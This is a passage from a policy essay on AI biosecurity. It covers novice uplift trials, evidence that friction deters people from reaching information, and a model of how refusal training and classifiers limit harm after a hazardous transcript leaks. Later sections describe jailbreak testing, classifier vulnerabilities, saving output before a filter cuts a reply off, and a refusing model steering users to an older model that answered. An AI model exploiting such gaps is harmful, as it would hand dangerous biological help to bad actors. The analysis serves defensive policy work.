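Only the computer trial found a large effect. Better models can't be the reason, because the laboratory and computer trials used models of about the same age, including some of the same models.

A correct answer from the model completes a task on a computer, but in a laboratory the person still has to do what the answer describes and notice when something goes wrong. Overconfidence also does more harm in a laboratory. In the computer trial, model users who said they were completely certain scored only about 45% on average. They lost a mark for each wrong answer, whereas a wrong choice in the laboratory could waste several days.

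The internet was also much more useful for some tasks than for others. People without models got only about 5% of the computer problems right, but more than half of the internet group in the laboratory learned from searches and videos how to keep human cells alive. The models therefore had more room to help with the computer problems.

The two results also conflict less than the headlines imply. The laboratory trial could not rule out a 2.5-fold gain on a typical task, and the computer trial did not test whether participants could carry out an experiment.

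The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The DNA task doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the models did badly on the part that needed no physical work. The user's skill may account for some of the discrepancy. The biggest gain in the computer trial was on a coding task, where people who could already program scored 78% with models and 17% without. In the laboratory trial, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed poorly on badly written prompts. A programmer may know how to give a model the files it needs, while a beginner may leave out a detail needed for the right answer.

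### A pilot study, and trials with specialists

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

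Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without had finished, and tests confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, so the people without AI had some live human help, which would have narrowed any gap.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. While designing it, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, and it frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some people found that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers running such studies should describe how AI changes people's work and worry less about statistical significance.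 Their observations support this, although nobody can estimate the size of an effect from descriptions alone.

AI developers also run trials with trained biologists, mainly on written plans. In a trial of 33 PhD-level biologists described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people with access to a model scored 0.64 out of 1, and people with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, access to Claude Opus 4.5 raised experts' scores on a virus reconstruction task by a factor of 1.97. The ratio in the newer trial was lower, at about 1.7, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that the newer model is less helpful.

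In these trials, a developer tested its own products, and outsiders largely have to trust the grading. Still, Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

The results also fit Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people with relevant training gain more from written advice because they can recognise its mistakes. The results don't confirm this view, because the experts only wrote plans. No public trial seems to have tested whether a model makes trained biologists more successful in the lab, even though they are the people most likely to make good use of a leaked transcript.

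The earliest well-known trials, both from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because they involved no laboratory work and tested models far weaker than current ones. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some without, and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy that was not statistically significant. RAND had teams write plans for biological attacks and found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a model.

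### What is known about 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models handle poorly written prompts better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the models' advice. A beginner who receives the correct list of DNA pieces still has to assemble them, which 17 people in 2025 could not do.

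No finished laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with an open-weight model, describes the company's own laboratory trials as early-stage. It also reports a small trial in which people used Beam or another model to write plans, but the trial compared one model with another and involved no laboratory work.

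Researchers have also tested the newer models on laboratory decisions without any beginners involved. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI systems the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects, each cut off where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The systems interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

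A one-sentence hint often showed that the systems had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint but a beginner probably couldn't, which is another reason to expect live assistance to help trained people more. However, the benchmark is small, and each system attempted each task only once. Deciding what a drug company should do next may also be harder than working out why a beginner's cells have died.

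Another such test, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, covers 100 routine tasks and includes failed experiments and ambiguous images. These are closer to the problems a beginner would need help with. But this test too measures how well a model interprets evidence that someone else has collected, and a beginner may not collect the right evidence.

### The missing experiment

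A trial with three groups could separate the value of the text from the value of live assistance. The first group would have only the internet, the second would have the internet and a fixed transcript that experts had checked, and the third would have the internet and a live model. All three would attempt the same harmless task, such as the one at Los Alamos, and assessors would not know which group each participant was in.

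Many real transcripts contain mistakes, so a transcript checked for errors represents the most useful kind of leak. The researchers should produce it with the same model the third group uses, so that the trial doesn't also compare two models. It should include troubleshooting questions, because a bare list of steps would understate how useful transcripts can be.

| Result | What it would suggest about a leaked answer |
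|---|---|
| All three groups do equally well | Neither the text nor live assistance matters much for this task |
| The transcript and live groups do equally well, and better than the internet group | Most of the help is in the text, so a leak passes it on |
| Only the live group does better | Most of the help comes from follow-up questions, so a leak passes on very little |
| The live group does best and the transcript group comes second | A leak passes on part of the help, and the two gaps show how much |
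| The transcript group does best | The model's later mistakes cost people more than its follow-up help was worth |

The first result would need careful interpretation, because three groups can also score the same when a task is so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that nobody does. If only the live group did better, most of the danger would come from access to the model, which a developer can still change. The DNA task shows how the last result could happen, since a short text with the correct list of pieces might well have helped more than a long conversation with a 2025 model that kept recommending the wrong ones.

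If the live group did best, its members might have benefited from asking questions, or the model might have given them a better first answer than the one in the transcript. Researchers could find out which by giving the live group the transcript as well, so that the two groups differed only in whether they could continue the conversation.

Cost is the main obstacle to a three-group trial. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), said that it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. A three-group trial would need to be larger. If 55% of the internet group and 69% of the live group succeeded, roughly as in the cell task, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the transcript group's success rate were halfway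 between those two, distinguishing it from the live group's would take nearly 800 people in each group.

A cheaper task would help. Making jam would cost very little and need no safety approval, but success at it might not predict success in a laboratory. A simple procedure with harmless bacteria is probably the best compromise. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift is easy to see. Such a task may be too hard even with AI, as in the Active Site trial, where almost nobody completed the core sequence with or without it.

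Their better suggestion is to divide the task into stages and let people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then record how many stages each person completed, how long each stage took, and what kinds of mistakes people made. These measures can reveal differences with fewer participants than a count of who finished.

Keeping AI away from the first two groups would also be harder than it was in 2025. Active Site blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search results, but four people in its internet group still reported occasional AI use. Outside a trial, many readers of a leaked transcript could paste it into another model, so the transcript group would represent only readers without access to a model that would discuss it.

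Even a large uplift in such a trial would not mean an equally large increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the Active Site trial would correspond to a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions about an event for which there is very little data, but a smaller increase in risk makes sense because an attacker would need more than laboratory skill.

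The trial would be most useful if researchers repeated it every year, giving the live group the newest model and the transcript group the same text as before. The transcript group's results should stay about the same, so any growth in the gap between the groups would show how quickly the advantage of live help over an old leak was increasing.

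## Whether extra effort deters people when the information is public

The trials gave people everything they needed to start. Outside a trial, people first have to get the information, and many who could get it don't try.

Some people think blocking one source of public information is pointless, because anyone who wants it will go to another. Others think small obstacles stop many people, even when getting past them takes only a few minutes. *Website Blocking Revisited*, by Danaher, Smith and Telang, describes the same dispute over film piracy. Many in the entertainment industry say that blocking pirate sites leads people to use legal ones, while critics say that pirates just move to another site.

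People who call blocking pointless are usually thinking of one determined person, while people who defend it are often thinking of a large group.

### How friction could work

Friction makes public information harder to reach, and a model's refusal is one form of friction. In 2017 testimony to a US congressional commission, the USCC, the political scientist Margaret Roberts compared friction, which takes people's time or money, to a tax on information.

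Suppose the best book on plum jam is in a library's basement, and readers have to fill in a slip and come back on Thursday. Some won't bother. One reader waits, but by Thursday her plums have gone soft. Another loses patience and uses a worse recipe, and his jam doesn't set. The library also has a slip naming each person who asked for the book.

Friction can therefore make people give up, delay them, push them into mistakes or expose them to detection. During a delay, a person might lose interest or a friend might notice something. Someone who turns from a good source to a poor one is more likely to make mistakes. Each extra purchase or question to a stranger could make somebody suspicious.

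All of these except giving up can affect a person who never considers abandoning the plan. A measure that deters hardly any determined people might still slow some of them down or help the police find them.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people are casually looking for a hazardous text and must get through three added steps to reach it. If each step turns away 20% of the people who get that far, 800 remain after the first step, 640 after the second and 512 after the third. If 1,000 determined people face the same steps and each step turns away only 2% of those who get that far, 941 remain after the third.

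How much the three steps reduce harm depends on which group would cause most of it. Suppose there are 1,000 casual seekers and only ten determined ones, but the determined ones account for 90% of the expected harm. The steps cut the total number of seekers from 1,010 to about 521 but reduce the expected harm by only about 10%, so a drop in website visits would overstate the benefit. If the casual seekers accounted for 90% of the expected harm instead, it would fall by about 45%.

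These numbers are invented, and the real pattern would be less regular. People who get past the first step are probably more persistent than average, so a smaller share would give up at later steps. Some steps also need to be learned only once. But the calculation leaves out delay, mistakes and detection. A 10% reduction could also be well worthwhile if the harm were an epidemic and the steps imposed little burden.

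The example also assumes that people stay in one group. Someone who is merely curious might become more serious after an easy success, so friction could matter more than it suggests. This is plausible, but evidence for it is hard to find.

### Censorship that is easy to get round

China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, but people can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) argues that censorship can be extremely effective even when it is easy to evade, and that a barrier people can evade serves the government better than a perfect one would. Keeping ordinary news from citizens is very different from restricting weapons instructions, but a barrier that is easy to evade could work in both cases.

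Roberts analysed a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. According to a reader's account in *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ*, a thread on an internet freedom forum, 60% of respondents had ever used the internet, and 52% of those knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of all respondents, or roughly one in six of those who knew it was possible, had ever bypassed it. The others mostly said that it was inconvenient, that they didn't know how, or that they had no reason to, rather than that they were afraid.

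Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, roughly compared mainland China with Hong Kong, which the firewall did not cover. They estimated that 1.7% of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter each day, about 65 times the mainland's 0.026%. The estimate relies on a small sample of location-tagged posts. The mainland users who reached Twitter tended to live in cities and know foreign languages, and they seemed more interested in technology and politics than users of its Chinese equivalent. If extra effort filters people who want weapons information in a similar way, those who remain will be more capable than average.

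But low use doesn't prove that the obstacle stops people, because they may not want what is behind it. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by removing most of the obstacle. They randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to a control group or to a group that got 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the firewall. (A Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, gives the number as roughly 1,400.) For four months, some of the students also received newsletters about foreign news sites as encouragement, followed by quizzes with small cash prizes.

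Nearly half of the students with the free tool never used it. SCCEI reports that less than 5% of those who got no encouragement used it to read foreign news. Encouragement raised students' average time on the New York Times' Chinese edition from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that during the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, months after the quizzes had ended, encouraged students still spent about nine minutes on the newspaper's site, compared with about two for the others. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access.

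For most of these students, a lack of interest was evidently a bigger barrier than the firewall. Chen and Yang think that the students undervalued uncensored news because they had never had it, so past difficulty getting it may have caused some of the lack of interest.

The experiment suggests that making hazardous information slightly easier to reach would not by itself lead ordinary people to read it, but that publicity can. A news story about a chatbot's dangerous answers tells people that the information exists and is worth having, much as the newsletters did. Someone who already wants to build a weapon needs no such encouragement, so the experiment offers little evidence about the determined group.

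### A block that taught people to evade

Friction can also backfire. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people on the mainland used to share photographs. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts tagged with locations in mainland China from that September and October. An average of 6,368 people in their sample posted each day before the block, and 3,376 did afterwards, or 53% as many. The people who still posted must have been using a VPN or something similar.

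Researchers had estimated that only 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users evaded censorship. After China blocked Instagram, one VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in the country. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram, though the estimate depends on assumptions about how often people post and tag their location.

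A VPN opens every blocked site, so people who wanted only Instagram could now read other blocked sites too. New users joined Twitter and Facebook and began looking at blocked political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". They distinguish it from the better-known Streisand effect, in which censorship makes people curious about the censored material itself. Instagram gained no new users from the block, and about half of its existing users stopped using it.

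Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Roughly half of the users apparently gave up something they enjoyed rather than complete a short download, and the other half became harder to censor. The users who stayed tended to be those who received the most likes and comments, which suggests that people put up with friction when they already have a strong habit. In REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts calls crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of friction because they make people willing to search.

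### Blocking one pirate site or many

In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares the three rounds using records from a company that tracks volunteers' web browsing. It tests whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than people who had rarely or never used them.

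| Block | Other piracy sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 2012 | More visits to similar sites | More visits | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fewer visits to file-storage sites, no clear fall elsewhere | More visits | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fewer visits | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

The percentages apply to people who had used the blocked sites. These people rarely visited paid sites, so the percentages represent small changes in the number of visits. The increase in 2014 amounts to about one extra visit per person every four to six months.

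Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites mattered because searching takes effort. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading a virus. Many people had used link sites to reach the storage sites that held pirated films. In 2013, with those link sites blocked, visits to the storage sites fell, but visits to torrent sites, which people reached in other ways, did not. If the blocks had simply frightened people, visits to both should have fallen.

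In the 2014 figures, visits to other piracy sites fell from 179 a month to 62 among the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. The block seems to have deterred even these most committed pirates, but it may not explain the whole drop, because people selected for unusually heavy use tend to use less later anyway. Visits to these other sites were also falling slightly faster among heavier users before the block, and the researchers make no claim about the size of the block's effect on this group.

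The data covered only three months after each block, so people may have found new sites later. The researchers say they worked independently, though the Motion Picture Association gives money to their research group.

Closing a single site can have a measurable effect. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) studied 2,557 internet users in Brazil before and after police shut down the country's largest piracy site in 2015. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar piracy sites, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix, perhaps because of the price.

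That site is comparable to a chatbot that explains published papers, since both are convenient guides to material they don't store. The site collected about 150,000 links to films hosted elsewhere and presented them in Portuguese with a simple search bar, so shutting it down did not remove the films. The Brazilian case suggests that removing one such guide would deter a few people, while more would switch to another.

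Other studies give mixed results. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that legal viewing rose by 3.1% and 8.1% after blocks in India and by 5.2% after blocks in Brazil, but visits to unblocked piracy sites also rose. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a study in which blocks reduced piracy but did not significantly increase the use of paid services, and some households learned to bypass them.

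### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the number of paracetamol tablets that shops could sell in one pack, to reduce deaths from overdoses. The drug remained cheap and widely available. The psychiatrist Keith Hawton and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2013 that England and Wales had 43% fewer paracetamol overdose deaths after the limit than expected from the earlier trend, or about 765 fewer over 11 years.

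The law applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. An earlier analysis found that deaths from some other drugs had fallen around the same time, which made the cause uncertain. Hawton and colleagues found that allowing for other suicides and poisonings made little difference to their result. However, researchers in Scotland did not find a clear benefit there.

If the limit did save lives, it was probably because many overdoses happen during a short crisis, when people use whatever is in the house. A small obstacle can be enough if the crisis passes before the person gets around it. Someone who spends months on a weapons project has plenty of time to get around one, though the delay might still give other people time to notice.

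The limit also restricted a material, and it was already common knowledge that an overdose was dangerous. The case therefore supports controls on materials, such as the checks on synthetic DNA orders that Esvelt wants, more than it supports hiding information.

### Removing extremist manuals

Terrorist manuals are the closest match to a leaked chatbot answer, but the evidence about removing them is the weakest. In 2010 British intelligence officers reportedly replaced the bomb-making instructions in the first issue of an English-language al-Qaeda magazine with cupcake recipes. The magazine's makers released a correct version about two weeks later. In 2013 the surviving Boston Marathon bomber told investigators that he and his brother had learned bomb-making from the magazine.

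The sabotage thus caused a short delay but did not stop two determined readers three years later. Nobody knows whether other people opened the spoiled file, found nothing useful and lost interest.

Researchers have measured removals of extremist propaganda more carefully. In *Disrupting Daesh* (2017), Maura Conway and colleagues found that Twitter suspended accounts that supported Islamic State much faster than accounts that supported other jihadist groups. The Islamic State supporters had trouble keeping followers and repeatedly had to rebuild their networks. Many also linked to material on other platforms, some of which was still available.

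That is good evidence that persistent removal makes it harder to reach a wide audience. But propaganda has to reach people who aren't looking for it, while a manual can do harm even if only one reader finds it. No study seems to have measured whether removing manuals makes people who want them less likely to get them or to carry out an attack.

British law adds a risk of detection, because possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime if the person has no reasonable excuse. Police can then arrest someone who has the instructions but has not yet acted on them. This may matter more than the removals, since it can affect a determined person who would easily find another copy.

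### How well the evidence fits weapons knowledge

| Evidence | Information or materials | Kind of act | One source or many | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall and the free tool | Information | Everyday browsing | Many sites, but one tool opens them all | Fairly well to curious people, poorly to determined ones |
| The Instagram block | Information | A strong daily habit | One site | Best as a warning about sudden blocks on things people already use |
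| The piracy blocks | Information (films) | Repeated leisure use | One site, then many | Well on the number of sources, poorly on motives |
| Paracetamol packs | Materials | Often impulsive | Many shops | Poorly to information, better to controls on materials |
| Extremist manuals | Information | Usually planned | Often one copy or platform at a time | Well in subject, but there is little evidence |

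In the studies of large numbers of people, most wanted something harmless and often had an acceptable alternative, such as domestic social networks for Chinese internet users or Netflix for British pirates. Extra effort deters people well when their easiest alternative is harmless. Someone who is only curious might watch a documentary if they can't get bomb-making instructions, but that won't satisfy someone who wants to build a bomb, and their easiest alternative is probably another source of instructions.

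The piracy results suggest that one developer's restrictions would achieve little if several similar chatbots still answered the question. If nearly all of them refused, a user would have to search through papers, find a jailbreak or install an uncensored model. That effort would probably deter a fair number of casual seekers. None of these studies gives a figure for determined seekers that could replace the invented 2%.

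### What friction costs

Extra effort can deter legitimate users the most, because many of them behave like the casual seekers in the worked example. A doctor who wants one fact about a toxin between appointments may give up sooner than someone who has been planning an attack for months. If each of three steps turned away 20% of the legitimate users who reached it, almost half would go without the information.

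The risk of detection also affects researchers. In 2008 British police arrested a postgraduate at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research. The police held him for about a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000 in compensation. Other researchers who heard about the case might reasonably have avoided the subject.

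Friction can also send people to less guarded sources, as the Instagram block did. If a chatbot suddenly began refusing ordinary chemistry questions, some annoyed students might install an uncensored model to finish their homework. That model would also answer their other questions, including dangerous ones they had not thought of asking before. The developer could no longer see what they asked, or suspend their accounts if they asked how to make a poison. Banning a jailbreaking forum involves a similar trade-off.

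Restrictions can draw attention to what they hide. Hobbs and Roberts mention a case in which a French intelligence agency allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed. The request became news, and the page became the most viewed on the site. Blocking Instagram did not draw this kind of attention to it, probably because its users already knew what was there. A hazardous transcript is more like the encyclopedia article, since few people would have heard of it before somebody tried to suppress it.

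A company can avoid publicity by removing material quietly, and Roberts has found that friction reduces access most when people don't notice it. But people who don't know about a removal can't appeal it, and outsiders can't check whether the company removed only dangerous text.

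## What later refusal training can and cannot reduce

A developer who patches a model after a disclosure makes the information harder to get from that model but does not remove existing copies. Blocking a website has a similar effect.

If a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about a hazardous topic, people who saved its earlier answers still have them, but they can no longer ask that model for help when something goes wrong. People who never saw those answers can't get the information from that model. Either group might find another model that still answers questions about the topic.

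### Whom each remedy affects

After a disclosure, a developer can train the model to refuse, add or adjust a classifier, suspend accounts, or restrict a subject to approved users.

| Remedy | People who already have the answer | Readers of a posted transcript | People who ask later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Keep the text but may lose follow-up help | Can read the text, but the model may refuse to explain it | Get a refusal unless they have a working jailbreak |
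| Classifier | As above, and jailbreaks are harder to find | As above | As above, but more harmless questions may also fail |
| Account suspension | Lose all help from the model until they open another account | Unaffected unless they also use the model and the developer notices them | Affected only if the developer notices them |
| Approved users only | Lose follow-up help unless approved | Lose explanations unless approved | Get help only if approved |

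None of these remedies affects someone who has saved the answer and needs nothing more from the model.

Refusal training works very well on plainly harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of them in testing. The model also refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer training doesn't always involve this trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

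Refusal training handles plain requests more easily than jailbreaks, which change faster than developers can retrain a large model. Piet and colleagues note that a model's refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining is slow and expensive. Developers can update a separate classifier much more often, so it is usually the better tool for a quick fix.

### A simple model

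A rough calculation can show how much a fix achieves once a transcript is public. It covers people who would have got dangerous help from the chatbot without the fix. It can use any scale of usefulness where zero means no better than an ordinary web search.

- L is the usefulness of live help from the chatbot.
- A is the usefulness of another available model.
- T is the usefulness of the transcript.
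- e is the share of requests that the fix blocks.
- d is the share of blocked users who turn to another model.

The average usefulness after the fix is then:

(1 − e)L + e[dA + (1 − d)T]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 4, A is 3, e is 0.9 and d is 0.5. If 100 people each make one request, ten get past the fix and receive help worth 4. Of the other 90, 45 get help worth 3 from another model and 45 use the transcript. If the transcript is worth 1, the fix cuts the average usefulness from 4 to 2.2, a reduction of 45%.

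If the transcript is worth 3, the average is 3.1 and the cut is only 22.5%. The fix blocks as many requests as before, but the people it blocks lose less.

The reduction also equals e[d(L − A) + (1 − d)(L − T)], so a fix helps only to the extent that the alternatives are worse than live help. When A and T are both 3, even a perfect fix cuts usefulness by at most a quarter.

| What changes (L = 4 and d = 0.5 throughout) | Average usefulness | Cut |
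|---|---|---|
| No transcript exists (T = 0, A = 3, e = 0.9) | 1.75 | 56% |
| Poor transcript (T = 1, A = 3, e = 0.9) | 2.2 | 45% |
| Good transcript (T = 3, A = 3, e = 0.9) | 3.1 | 22.5% |
| Poor transcript, nearly perfect fix (T = 1, A = 3, e = 0.99) | 2.02 | 49.5% |
| Poor transcript, weak alternative model (T = 1, A = 1, e = 0.9) | 1.3 | 67.5% |
| Good transcript, equally good alternative model (T = 3, A = 4, e = 0.9) | 3.55 | 11% |

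With a poor transcript, blocking 99% of requests instead of 90% adds only 4.5 percentage points to the reduction, while making the alternative model much worse adds 22.5 points. The developer controls its own refusal training but usually has no control over other companies' models.

T is high when the transcript is correct and complete, includes answers to the questions a beginner would ask, and covers a task that depends mostly on information. T is low when the transcript contains mistakes or when the work needs constant adjustment. A is high when another model is about as capable and will answer, perhaps because the same jailbreak works on it.

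Jailbreaks often make a model less accurate, so a weaker model that answers freely may be more useful than a stronger one that has been jailbroken. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. Blocking such a jailbreak might push its users towards something more useful to them.

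### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that everyone who avoids other models has the transcript. If only one person in ten can find it, a transcript worth 3 adds an average of 0.3, and the cut rises from 22.5% to about 53%. A good transcript that hardly anyone can find therefore weakens the fix less than a poor one that everyone has.

It also treats the other model and the transcript as separate choices, but someone can paste the transcript into the other model and ask for an explanation. The combination may be more useful than either alone.

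Averages also hide the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the fix, a person who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same jailbreak will often give the same result each time. Still, e is lower for someone who keeps trying than for someone who gives up after one refusal.

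Finally, the calculation estimates usefulness rather than harm. It leaves out what the person wants to do, whether anyone catches them, and how much the fix hinders people with legitimate questions.

### How much a fix can block

A developer can use one example of a new jailbreak to block others like it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Peng and colleagues who studied unlearning, tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had an AI model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and trained a classifier on the results.

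Across three models, the best method cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%, while barely increasing refusals of ordinary requests. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used the full set.

These results would put e above 0.9, but only for jailbreaks that resemble ones the developer has already seen. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise harmful output afterwards, and they warn that people who know how the defence works might design jailbreaks to avoid it. The models they tested are now old, but the basic method doesn't depend on them.

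Finding and fixing a jailbreak can take a while. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks testers had reported privately, but this took longer than it had hoped. Anthropic had also given less priority to checking conversations after they happened because it had not found the results useful enough.

The company therefore relies heavily on outsiders to report jailbreaks. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a subject, and more than 100 testers take part each month. It also pays firms to search criminal forums. Both efforts could miss someone who discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody.

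Automated searches might find some of these. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that combines a suspicious prompt with other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks than their regularly retrained classifier but caught some new kinds that the classifier missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts, since it raises too many false alarms to retrain a classifier by itself.

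### The latest classifier results

The best published results for classifiers come from Anthropic researchers. In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, a check that uses very little compute reads Claude's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a slower classifier, which judges the reply together with the question. The system would have refused 0.05% of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

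Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get past the safeguard. No method worked on all eight dangerous test questions, but the testers found one serious vulnerability, which the researchers define as a method that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

This is impressive, but the comparison with older systems is uncertain. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke an intermediate version completely, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

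A method that gets full answers to four of the eight questions doesn't count as a serious vulnerability, yet a user could save and post all four. The system also checks a reply while Claude is writing it, so a user could keep whatever appeared on the screen before the reply was cut off. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

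Classifiers also block nothing on platforms where they aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, though most of them were presumably doing ordinary paid work.

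A problem can also remain long after people in government know about it. In 2023 Esvelt helped prepare a demonstration for a White House meeting, using accurate instructions from ChatGPT for assembling a pathogen. According to the Star's copy of the New York Times investigation, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus nearly three years later, when reporters tried a standard jailbreak. The article doesn't describe that answer, which may have been much less useful than the one in 2023.

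### When the refusing model suggests another one

Esvelt told the Times that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. Reporters then asked Claude about the same microbe. It refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which detailed the conditions in which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop.

Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the suggestion was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. This makes sense as a general policy, because a less capable model should give worse help with a difficult project, and harmless users can still get an answer when the classifier misjudges their question.

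The policy worked badly here because the older model answered the question that the newer one had refused. For a question about a few facts, a less capable model may be nearly as good. Suggesting the older model also saves users the trouble of looking for an alternative, so d goes up. In the example with the poor transcript, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 would shrink the reduction from 45% to 27%. If the older model were worth 1 instead of 3, the same suggestion would do no damage, because the older model would be no better than the transcript.

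One of Anthropic's trials gives a rough idea of how much worse an older or smaller model might be. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Sonnet improved scores a little under half as much as Opus did, so if Opus were worth 4 on the invented scale, Sonnet would be worth about 1.8.

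The margins of error were more than ten points in either direction, and the trial tested written plans, not laboratory work. Its results still support Anthropic's decision to give stronger protection to Opus 4 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 and other weaker models only baseline safeguards because it thought they would add little to catastrophic risk even if malicious users had full access to them.

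Anthropic has since made switching automatic for some requests. When a classifier blocks a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to the less capable Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, the classifier blocked nearly all biology questions. In August, Anthropic narrowed it, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

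The fallback model also improves over time. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable model, and by August a newer Opus was receiving the questions considered too risky for Fable. Both models may become more useful to someone with a dangerous project even if the gap between them stays the same. The fallback therefore needs its own refusals and classifiers, and a developer should judge it by what it can do, not only by how far it trails the newest model.

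### Open-weight models as substitutes

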